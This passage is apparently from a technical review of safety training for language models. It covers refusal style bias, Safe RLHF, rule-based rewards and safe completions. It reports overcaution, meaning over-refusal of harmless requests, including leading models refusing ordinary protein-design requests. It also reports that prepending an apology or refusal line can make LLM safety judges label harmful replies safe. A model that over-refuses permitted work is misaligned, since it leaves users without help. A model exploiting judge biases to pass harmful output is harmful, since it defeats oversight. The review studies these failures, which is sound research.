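The loss of safety was small for Llama but somewhat larger for Mistral-7B. Mistral's compliance rate was 6 percent on AdvBench and 8 percent on MaliciousInstruct after training on request-specific reasons alone, compared with 1 and 0 percent after training on the full stock refusal. On four other benchmarks, most of which include prompts designed to get around safety training, models trained only on the reasons were about as safe as those trained on the full refusal.

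Brevity does not seem to be the main problem, since the bare statement did better than the statement with a reason attached. The one-sentence reasons are stronger evidence, because they were about as short as the bare statements (98 characters on average, against 89), yet the model answered 74 percent of the harmless questions instead of 48 percent. Even the friendly opening "Thank you for asking!" lowered the rate from 71 to 44 percent. It contains no refusal, but it appeared only in responses to harmful requests, so the model could learn to associate it with declining.

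However, whether short or long refusals do more damage depends on the amount of data. When Kim and Kim increased the safety examples from 256 to 2,048, Llama's answer rate fell to 16 percent after training on bare refusal statements, but only to 35 percent after training on statements with reasons. After training on reasons alone, it was still 70 percent. Many short refusals can therefore lower the answer rate more than the same number of long ones, perhaps because they contain only the stock refusal.

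A model can also learn to associate the refusal statement with particular words in a request. In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the statement only when a harmful training request contained a chosen word. Llama's answer rate on harmless questions containing that word fell from 88 to 72 percent for "shoot" and from 64 to 52 percent for "steal". The results for "money" were less specific, since the answer rate on questions containing it fell sharply whichever word the researchers chose.

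The considerate refusal to the man who wants to read his girlfriend's messages gives a reason specific to his request, instead of only calling such behaviour wrong, as a generic refusal would. But if the chatbot gives only a reason, he may be unsure whether it is declining, which conflicts with the principle of being open about refusing. One compromise is to put the refusal statement at the end, which also reduced over-refusal.

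These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, and the effects may differ in preference training. If both responses in a DPO pair begin with the same words, those words add the same amount to both rewards and cancel out of the margin. A stock opening therefore provides a direct signal only when just one response has it. In a typical safety pair, only the refusal does, so the problem could be at least as bad in DPO, but Kim and Kim did not test this.

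Rewriting can also create a new style gap. If one language model polishes all the safe responses, the phrases it uses often become a marker of safety. Having the same model rewrite the harmful responses would avoid this, but many models will refuse to polish harmful text, such as a guide to secret surveillance.

### Filtering by quality

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, tested something close to filtering. They took 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with safe requests and half with unsafe ones. For each response, they estimated how much seeing the request reduces a model's uncertainty about the next word:

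$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

Here H(y) is the model's average uncertainty per token without the request x, and H(y|x) is its uncertainty with the request. Zhao and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the model understands the response well. They split the pairs in half by how close the chosen and rejected responses were in value, and ran ordinary DPO on each half.

The unbalanced half gave larger reward margins during training, but the balanced half gave safer models. Mistral-7B scored 1.28 percent better on the safety benchmark StrongReject and 4 percent better on XSTest when trained on the balanced half. Qwen-2-7B showed a similar pattern. As in *More is Less*, pairs that were easier to fit led to worse results, though here the differences were small. The measure is also not a quality score, so the result supports filtering only indirectly.

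Zhao and colleagues argue against filtering because it discards information. Generating new pairs takes substantial resources, and pairs balanced for one model may not be balanced for another. They instead keep every pair and reduce the weight of whichever response the model understands better. They report that this improved the safety of Qwen-2-7B on StrongReject by 8.01 percent over the baseline methods.

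In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs, the safer response won in 850, and it was better written in 620 of those and worse written in 230. To make these groups equal with a filter, the developer would have to drop 390 of the 620 pairs, which are the best examples of how to decline. Giving each of the 620 pairs a weight of 0.37 would balance the groups without losing any of them.

A developer should filter on style alone, not on an overall score that includes helpfulness. A considerate refusal might get 5 out of 5 for style but only 1 for helpfulness, so its overall score would match only that of a badly written harmful guide. Selecting such pairs would reverse the style gap instead of closing it. The relevance filter in *More is Less* may have had a related problem. A refusal does not do what the prompt asks, so if GPT-4 gave refusals low relevance scores, the filter removed many of the clearest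 safety pairs.

### Pairs that separate safety from good writing

Some added pairs have two well-written answers, only one of which is safe. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) built such pairs and labelled the harmful answer as chosen, to study how reward models can learn to prefer harmful answers. Each pair has a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one in one of eight areas of everyday advice, such as medicine or finance. A developer training for safety would reverse the labels.

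The harmful answers were generated first and the sound ones in a separate pass, because a model that generates both at once may make them contrast, introducing differences in style that a reward model can exploit. The generator was also told not to present the sound answer as a correction, and not to recommend a doctor when a direct answer was safe. Half of the harmful answers urged a damaging action and the other half discouraged a necessary one, so the safe answer could not be identified by caution alone.

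The researchers set the length and amount of hedging for each batch without regard to the label. In the medical training pairs, the harmful answers were 5.8 percent shorter than the sound ones and had 1.6 percent fewer hedging words. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs, so a reward model could not pass the test by recognising DeepSeek's style. The test pairs were less closely matched, with harmful answers averaging 3.4 hedging words and sound ones 2.6.

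This method works better for bad advice than for dangerous requests. A sound answer about a child's fever can be as helpful as a harmful one, and is usually more helpful. But a refusal to help someone spy on his girlfriend cannot be as helpful as a guide to doing it, so the two responses can be equal only in style.

The other useful kind of pair has two safe answers, one better written than the other. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) shows what can happen without them. The study trained models to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO on pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer. After DPO, the models still refused every harmful test request and wrongly refused only 11 percent of harmless ones, but 94 to 95 percent of their refusals were rated low quality. Before DPO, 32 or 45 percent of refusals, depending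 on the training data, had been rated medium or high quality. The study attributes the decline to DPO rewarding only the preference for one response over the other, which gives the model no incentive to write fluent Hausa.

Pairs of a fluent refusal and a broken one would supply that incentive, though in DPO they also risk likelihood displacement.

The better answer also needs to be better for the right reason. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the more polite one was marked as better. This model then preferred the harmful answer in 9.5 percent of the test pairs, up from none before training. The polite answers were less specific and 29 percent longer, with 37 percent more hedging, and the reward model had become more sensitive to hedging. Adding pairs about quality without enough safety pairs can therefore make a reward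 model more likely to prefer a harmful answer because it is fluent.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents a more general way to break such links in a reward model. A language model changes one important attribute of an answer, for example by making it less clear, and the original and changed versions form a pair. Other pairs put two existing answers under an unrelated question. Neither addresses that question, so the reward model should learn to ignore their remaining differences, such as length. Varied safe responses also help. Feng and colleagues found that safety guards trained on Aegis2, which includes many such responses, were much harder to fool with a refusal phrase.

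The two-feature reward model from earlier can help a developer choose which pairs to add first. A developer might have four responses to the same request: a considerate refusal and a fluent guide, each with a quality score of 0.9, and a curt refusal and a clumsy guide, each with a score of 0.2. Ranking the considerate refusal above the curt one requires a positive quality weight b. Ranking the curt refusal above the fluent guide requires a safety weight a greater than 0.7b. A reward model that ranks both pairs correctly will also rank either refusal above either guide. Many safety datasets already have plenty of pairs that rank a curt refusal above a fluent guide, so they would benefit more from new pairs that compare two refusals.

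## Scoring safety and helpfulness separately

New pairs cannot close the whole gap, because a man who wants to read his girlfriend's messages will find even a well-written refusal less useful than a guide. Some developers therefore leave the gap in the data and change the objective, the quantity the model is trained to maximise. They score safety and helpfulness separately, then combine the scores with a formula.

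With separate labels, the guide can score higher on helpfulness and the curt refusal higher on safety. The developer can then change how much each score counts without collecting new labels.

### Safe RLHF and the limit on cost

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues train two models on separate labels like those in PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons to give more harmful responses a higher cost. The cost model also learns from a safe-or-unsafe label on each response, which pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. Comparisons alone could not set this zero point, because the less harmful of two responses may still be harmful.

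Ideally, the chatbot would earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

R is the reward, C is the cost, θ stands for the chatbot's weights, and d sets how strict the limit is. To train under this limit, they turn it into a penalty:

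$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \Big[ -\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda \big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big) \Big]$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes harm. It rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the model meets the limit, so that training can return to improving helpfulness. In the version that Ji, Hong and colleagues used with PKU-SafeRLHF, the training signal is also divided by 1 + λ. A λ of 1 then gives reward and cost equal weight, and a λ of 9 gives cost 90 percent of the weight.

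Because the limit applies to the average cost, a set of responses can meet it even if one is very harmful. For example, if d is 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 meet the limit because their average is −0.4.

Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and intermediate weights still did worse than the multiplier. Training on a single overall preference made the model more helpful, but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human evaluators rated the final model as more helpful than the original. Some of this improvement may come from new prompts that the researchers wrote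 between rounds to expose weaknesses.

Later methods mostly changed the constraint or how they enforce it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the model meets the limit; RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs; and SafeDPO, which doesn't use reinforcement learning. The paper's own method applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

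### Rule-based rewards

A cost model still has to learn from examples what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote OpenAI's policy down as yes-or-no propositions about a response. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, or that it judges the user. A grader, which is itself a language model, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward adds these estimates to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

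$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Each φ is a number computed from the grader's estimates, and each w is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses to every safety prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. They then chose weights that made the total reward rank the responses in that order. The helpfulness reward model alone did not separate these three kinds of response. This method compares good refusals with bad ones, a comparison that many safety datasets lack.

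In a blind comparison, researchers familiar with the policy judged three versions of a large model:

| Training data or reward | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the first two columns and weights them equally. The rule-based model has the best F1, but the model trained on human labels (second row) is safer. A developer who cares more about avoiding unsafe content than avoiding over-refusal might prefer the model trained on human labels.

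At first, the human-labelled model refused every harmless request in the test set, although safety data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data. The annotators had been told to collect varied responses, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal marked as bad. The data therefore had three times as many examples where refusing was right as where it was wrong. The researchers fixed this by adding poorly ranked refusals to all the harmless prompts. A rule-based reward avoids the problem because it penalises any unnecessary refusal the model produces during training.

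A developer who writes rules must also decide what a good refusal looks like. For most forbidden requests, Mu and colleagues wanted only a brief apology and a statement of inability. The considerate refusal to the man who wants to spy on his girlfriend would probably lose points for length, and perhaps for judging him by calling his plan a betrayal of trust. OpenAI's next method reversed this preference for minimal refusals.

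Newer work still uses separate graders. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives a safe response to a sensitive but acceptable request 0.5 points, plus 1 more if it complies, so a refusal earns only a third of the full score. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the scores from a helpfulness reward model and a judge that checks for refusals on harmless prompts.

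### Safe completions

Refusal training depends heavily on how a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is asked for the specifications of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request sounded like a technical exercise, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request. Such requests are dual-use, meaning the information has both legitimate and harmful uses.

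Yuan and colleagues wanted training to judge the response instead of the request. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards each response with the product of two scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score s is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline, minor one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something useful. The considerate refusal would therefore score well above the curt one on helpfulness too.

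OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The old policy forbade advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new test is whether a response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of common car-theft methods, but not targeted help. It should still politely refuse a user who states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

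### Four responses under different formulas

The table uses invented scores for four possible responses to the man who wants to read his girlfriend's messages. The helpful redirection declines and offers to help him talk to her. The last response is a fluent overview of how monitoring apps work that reveals slightly more than the policy allows. The table compares OpenAI's method, which multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, with a weighted sum and a hard constraint. The hard constraint accepts only responses with a safety score of at least 0.9, then ranks them by helpfulness.

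| Response | h | s | Sum, s + 2h | Product, h·s | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fluent harmful answer | 0.9 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 | Rejected |
| Helpful redirection | 0.6 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fluent answer, mild violation | 0.95 | 0.7 | 2.60 | 0.665 | Rejected |

The sum ranks the harmful answer above the curt refusal, just as the two-feature reward model did with the same weights. The product corrects this, because an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a total of 0 however helpful it is. But the mild violation still scores higher than the redirection, by 0.665 to 0.60. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within the limits of the policy, yet under this formula extra helpfulness can still make up for some harm.

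How unsafe the fluent answer can be and still score highest depends on the best safe alternative. It beats the redirection whenever its safety score is above 0.63. If the model's only safe response were the curt refusal, a safety score of 0.11 would be enough. Poor refusals therefore make it easier for violations to win, so a developer who multiplies the two scores still needs the model to produce good refusals. Squaring the safety score would also help, since the mild violation would then score 0.47 and lose to the redirection.

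Under the hard constraint, the redirection wins, but this depends on the threshold. At 0.7, the mild violation would pass and win by 0.95 to 0.60. A hard constraint also treats mild and severe violations as equally bad, so it gives a model that is going to break the rule no incentive to choose a milder violation. The product does reward milder violations over severe ones.

A limit on the average safety score, like the one in *Safe RLHF*, is looser. If the scores only had to average 0.9, the model could give the mild violation a third of the time and the redirection otherwise. Its average helpfulness would be 0.72, compared with 0.60 if it always redirected.

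*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, returns to adding the two scores but gives safety enough weight to dominate the total. The safety score is either 0 or 1, so even a curt refusal would score higher than any unsafe answer, however helpful. A separate penalty discourages the model from refusing harmless requests.

### What OpenAI's experiments found

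Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled models shared an architecture and training recipe, modelled on OpenAI's o4-mini, and differed only in safety training. The production models were o3, trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, trained on safe completions. The production models also differ in data and general ability, so the controlled pair is the better test of the method.

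The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had a reasoning model grade four responses to each. In the controlled pair of models, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but that score covers only safe responses, so the two models are scored on different sets of responses. The scale also gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a higher mark to a response that offers alternatives, and the training rewarded offering alternatives.

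The human ratings are more independent, because the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy. They compared pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five people judging each pair. The safety column shows the share of responses rated safe or borderline safe, and the last column shows how often each model's response was rated strictly more helpful than the other's.

| Model | Safety | More helpful |
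|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Helpfulness improved much more than safety. The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the worst failures, fell by 33 percent in the controlled pair and by 50 percent in the production pair.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

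In one result from the controlled pair, however, safe-completion training made the model slightly less safe on malicious prompts in the illicit category, which covers two thirds of the test prompts. Yuan and colleagues say the extra failures were probably less severe, which is what one would expect from a formula that penalises minor violations only lightly. A developer whose policy forbids any assistance with malicious requests would still count the result as a loss.

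Scoring safety and helpfulness separately does not guarantee that training will produce responses that are both safe and helpful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used DPO to train agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Safer agents were less helpful across all training setups, and training for both goals at once only moved agents along the same trade-off line, even though the training data included models that scored highly on both. Gathering information and giving the user clear options before acting was a simple strategy that usually did well.

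### When the safety score depends on style

A separate safety score can still carry the same style bias as a single label. Separating the labels removes helpfulness from the safety question, but the responses in each pair still differ in style. A cost model trained on curt refusals and fluent harmful answers could learn to score fluent writing as harmful. The multiplier would then penalise fluent writing in safe answers too.

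The bias can also favour harmful answers. Suppose the man's guide ends with a paragraph about respecting privacy, which raises its safety score from 0 to 0.7. The product of its safety and helpfulness scores then rises from 0 to 0.63, which is higher than the redirection's. The helpfulness score can be wrong too, since some existing reward models give partial compliance low marks.

None of the experiments above isolates this kind of bias, but in the work on rule-based rewards, models trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of grader on responses they had labelled by hand. The smallest was right about 44 percent of the time and the largest about 94 percent. Mu and colleagues also warn that replacing human feedback with a language model's could magnify the model's biases.

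*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents with graded safety criteria, guards against a different shortcut. A model could satisfy the safety criteria by omitting all its written reasoning, so *RUBAS* subtracts 0.6 points when it does.

The best argument for scoring safety and helpfulness separately is that narrow questions are easier to grade and check. Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate at deciding whether a response contains an apology than at rating it against a long policy. If a grader makes mistakes on one question, developers can fix that question and apply the change to all the data. With a single overall preference, they might not learn what went wrong until training had finished.

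### Partial answers that leak harmful detail

Another objection is that a model trained to help as much as possible will sometimes help more than is safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version. They also multiply helpfulness by safety, but their safety score can only be 0 or 1, so a response with even a mild violation scores zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 0.56, although it had generated the test prompts.

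They sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by approach, and a judge model marked each one safe or unsafe:

| Approach | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General answer to the original request | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

Staying general was therefore no safer than answering directly. This may partly be because models choose general answers for riskier requests, so the table does not show that vagueness causes harm. But a general answer can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. In the spying example, an overview of monitoring apps still serves the man's original goal, while advice on raising his suspicions with his girlfriend offers him an alternative to spying.

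Uppaal and colleagues also showed the models the dual-use prompts that they had answered unsafely, and asked which approach they should take. GPT-5.4 often identified a limited answer or a refusal as appropriate, although it had originally given unsafe detail. When the researchers made small changes to the wording of the dual-use prompts, the models gave a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in about a quarter of cases.

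In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to keep the refusal and improve what comes after it. They use steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations while it writes, without retraining it. They first find one direction in these activations associated with refusing, and another that separates explained refusals from bare ones. When a request triggers the refusal direction, the method pushes the model towards refusing at the start of the response, then gradually shifts towards explanation and safe alternatives.

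Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards both refusal and alternatives raised the share of its responses to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative from 22.4 to 61.1 percent. The model answered 93.6 percent of harmless XSTest questions both before and after steering. However, the share of alternatives that leaked harmful content rose from 8.6 to 18.0 percent. Because the model also offered alternatives much more often, leaks rose from about 2 percent to about 13 percent of all responses to harmful requests. When the model was steered towards alternatives but not refusal, 24.9 percent of the alternatives leaked harmful content. Qwen2.5-7B already offered safe alternatives 84.3 percent of the time, and steering did not improve on that.

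Refusals can also reveal protected information. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested whether models would reveal a protected value they had already seen. They revealed it in 52 of 895 adversarial trials, and in 27 of those the model quoted the value while declining to share it. A safety score therefore has to cover the whole text, including any refusal.

### Auditing refusals and partial answers

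However, refusals are easier to audit than partial answers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared a simple program that searches for refusal phrases with a panel of three language models. The two methods agreed on whether the model had refused in 97.3 percent of 150 responses, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the program missed. Partial answers are harder to check because the auditor has to know which details are dangerous and whether the response reveals them.

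But the easy measure misses much of what matters. Weidener and colleagues asked 19 models for help with protein design, changing only the protein involved. Some were ordinary human proteins, and others were toxins or came from dangerous pathogens. These are results for four leading models from May 2026. Refusals include replies that deflect the request or answer a narrower one.

| Model | Refused, ordinary protein | Refused, dangerous protein | Partly answered, dangerous protein | Fully answered, dangerous protein |
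|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 2.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 64.3% | 16.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro most often gave a partial answer, which could be a good safe completion or a dangerous leak. Its refusal rate alone would make it look like a model that usually complies. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every request involving dangerous proteins, but so did the two previous versions of Opus, which refused only about a third of the requests about ordinary proteins. Opus 4.7's extra refusals therefore did not improve its detection of dangerous requests on this test.

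The leading developers had not settled on one approach by 2026. OpenAI adopted safe completions for GPT-5, yet GPT-5.5 mostly refused these biology requests. This may still be consistent with the method, which includes refusals that offer alternatives, because the table counts those as refusals. Anthropic's constitution treats hidden withholding as worse than partial help. The Claude refusals may be weak evidence of how Anthropic trains its models, because 99.8 percent of them gave the same type of reason. Weidener and colleagues think the whole service, including any filters around the model, may be responsible.

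Partial answers were also uncommon outside biology. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, models fully complied with 17 percent of the requests tested and partly complied with 4 percent. They gave no reason in 23 percent of their refusals. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that safe completions were rare. The GPT-5 family produced the most, at an average of 7.9 percent.

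## Testing whether style changes a safety verdict

Scoring safety separately from helpfulness only works if the safety score does not depend on style. A developer can test this by changing a response's style without changing how safe it is, then checking whether the safety score from the reward model or LLM judge changes.

### Four versions of one response

The test uses four responses to each request, a polished and a clumsy version of both a safe response and a harmful one. For the man who wants to read his girlfriend's messages, the polished versions are the considerate refusal and the fluent guide. The clumsy refusal gives the same reason and offers the same help in muddled prose, and the clumsy guide gives the same steps in garbled wording. A fifth response is the fluent guide, unchanged except for a stock apology at the start.

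The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Invented example | Considerate refusal | Clumsy refusal | Fluent guide | Clumsy guide | Apology, then fluent guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Model B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Model C | 8.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 |

All three models score the considerate refusal well above the fluent guide, so they would all pass a test that used only well-written responses.

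Model A fails when it compares the clumsy refusal with the fluent guide, because it gives the harmful guide 6.0 and the refusal 5.0. This result shows that "fluency excuses harm" in Model A, where polishing a response adds 3.5 points and making it safe adds only 2.5.

Model B scores both refusals above both guides, so it would get full marks on any test that compares safe responses with harmful ones. Its fault, "safety means low quality", appears only when the two refusals are compared, where the clumsy one scores 8.0 and the other 6.0.

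Model C gets every comparison among the four basic versions right. But adding the apology to the fluent guide raises its score by 5.2 points, putting it above the clumsy refusal, which shows that the model relies on refusal phrases. The developer can also run this check in reverse by deleting "I can't help with that" from a refusal and keeping the reason, which should barely change the score.

A judge that rates only safety should score the two refusals equally, while a reward model for overall quality should prefer the considerate one. The developer should also run the test on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the safe response is a full answer. Otherwise every safe response in the test is a refusal, and the developer cannot tell whether the score measures safety or refusal.

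One request is too few to judge by, so the developer should count how often each comparison goes wrong over many requests. With 200 requests, the error rate is uncertain by up to 7 percentage points either way. Error rates can also be compared across reward models, whereas raw scores can't because each model uses a different scale. If an LLM judge compares responses side by side, the developer should run every pair in both orders.

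Rewriting can spoil the test, because the language model that does it leaves traces of its own style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) use a method that rewrites each response twice, first to add the feature under test and then to remove it. They compare the two rewrites, which carry the same traces. A person should still check that the clumsy guide is as harmful as the fluent one, since a guide too garbled to follow really is safer.

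### Adding an apology to unchanged text

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 LLM judges from five model families for this kind of mistake. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts on topics such as misinformation, toxicity and self-harm, and the researchers collected 2,303 pairs of responses to them. They varied five "artifacts", features that should not affect a safety verdict: an apology at the start, an invented source, a closing offer of more help, a wordier rewrite, and the order in which the judge sees the two responses.

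In the first test, the judge compares a response with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of cases in which the altered copy wins minus the percentage in which the original wins. The second test uses real pairs from two chatbots. The researchers add the artifact to all of one chatbot's responses and measure how many points its win rate changes. For order, a positive number means that the judge favours the response it sees first. The table shows eight of the 11 judges:

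| Judge | Apology, identical pairs | Apology, win rate | Wordier, identical pairs | Wordier, win rate | Order, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 | +18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −5 | 0 | −16 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −5 | −1 | −12 |
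| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 judges rated the copy with the apology as safer, by up to 98 percent according to the paper's summary (97 in its detailed results). These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because when two responses are otherwise identical, even a very slight preference for apologies can decide every case. In the win-rate test, which is closer to how developers use judges, the largest effect was 15 points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots.

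Wordiness had almost no effect in the second test, at 2 points or less for every judge, so length alone does not seem to mislead safety judges. But the wordier rewrites were not meant to be better written, so the test provides little evidence about whether fluency does.

Larger judge models agreed with the human annotators more often, but they were not consistently less sensitive to the artifacts. High agreement did not guarantee robustness, because a judge can match the human labels just by detecting apologies if most of the responses labelled safe contain one.

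Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote. The best jury combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two have opposite order biases. It was more robust than most single judges, but apologies and response order still affected its verdicts. Voting can only cancel biases that point in different directions, and nearly all the judges favored apologies, with only Command R clearly biased against them.

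These judges all date from 2024 or earlier. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested eight judges by adding fixed text before or after 600 unchanged replies, and most judges' verdicts barely changed. But adding a one-line refusal before a harmful reply changed about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with only 0.4 percent of Claude's. Telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone reduced the effect about tenfold. A developer whose judge fails the apology test should therefore try a new prompt before replacing the judge.

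Rewriting the whole response is closer to the four-version test. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite chatbot responses as bullet points, news prose or stories. The human annotator's verdicts hardly changed. But the story versions raised the HarmBench benchmark judge's miss rate for harmful responses by 24 percentage points, and two other judges' miss rates by 20 and 12 points. Llama Guard became slightly stricter, and bullet points sometimes made judges more accurate.

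Attacks on chatbots also change the style of responses, often unintentionally. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human-verified labels on responses from different chatbots under different attacks. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance, because each chatbot has its own way of writing and attacks distort it further. According to the paper, many attacks looked more successful than they were because judges labeled responses harmful when they weren't.

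### RM-Bench and the plainer refusal

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark for reward models that deliberately varies style. Each response is written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. The benchmark compares every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. Three are "hard" because the wrong response has the richer style, three are "normal" because the styles match, and three are "easy" because the correct response has the richer style.

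The safety part has 284 harmful requests, where refusing is correct, and 157 harmless ones that sound alarming, where answering is correct. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The last three models are 13-billion-parameter Tulu models trained on different data.

| Reward model | Harmful requests, refusal plainer | Harmful requests, same style | Harmful requests, refusal richer | Harmless requests, answer plainer |
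|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 96 | 98 | 99 | 66 |
| Tulu, trained on HH-RLHF | 88 | 90 | 89 | 44 |
| Tulu, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 8 | 46 | 87 | 31 |
| Tulu, trained on a preference mix | 94 | 69 | 32 | 78 |

The model trained on Arena votes behaves like Model A. Changing only the style moves its accuracy on harmful requests from 8 to 87 percent. Even when the styles match, it prefers the harmful answer slightly more than half the time, as one would expect from the votes of users who dislike refusals. For the model trained on the same amount of data from HH-RLHF, accuracy on harmful requests hardly depends on style.

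The last row shows the opposite pattern and looks more like Model B. On harmful requests, this model usually picks the plainer response, whether that is a refusal or a harmful answer. On ordinary chat questions it tends to pick the richer style, so its accuracy is 89 percent when the correct answer is the richer one and 21 percent when it is the plainer one. The model therefore appears to reward detail and formatting in general but penalise them on harmful requests. A reward model that had learned a separate quality weight for risky requests would behave this way.

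Another possible explanation is that reward models mark down some of RM-Bench's long refusals for being irrelevant. One refusal, for example, answers a question about getting past a bank's security with a formatted list that recommends using strong passwords and contacting customer service. Deciding between the explanations would require comparing two refusals directly, which RM-Bench never does.

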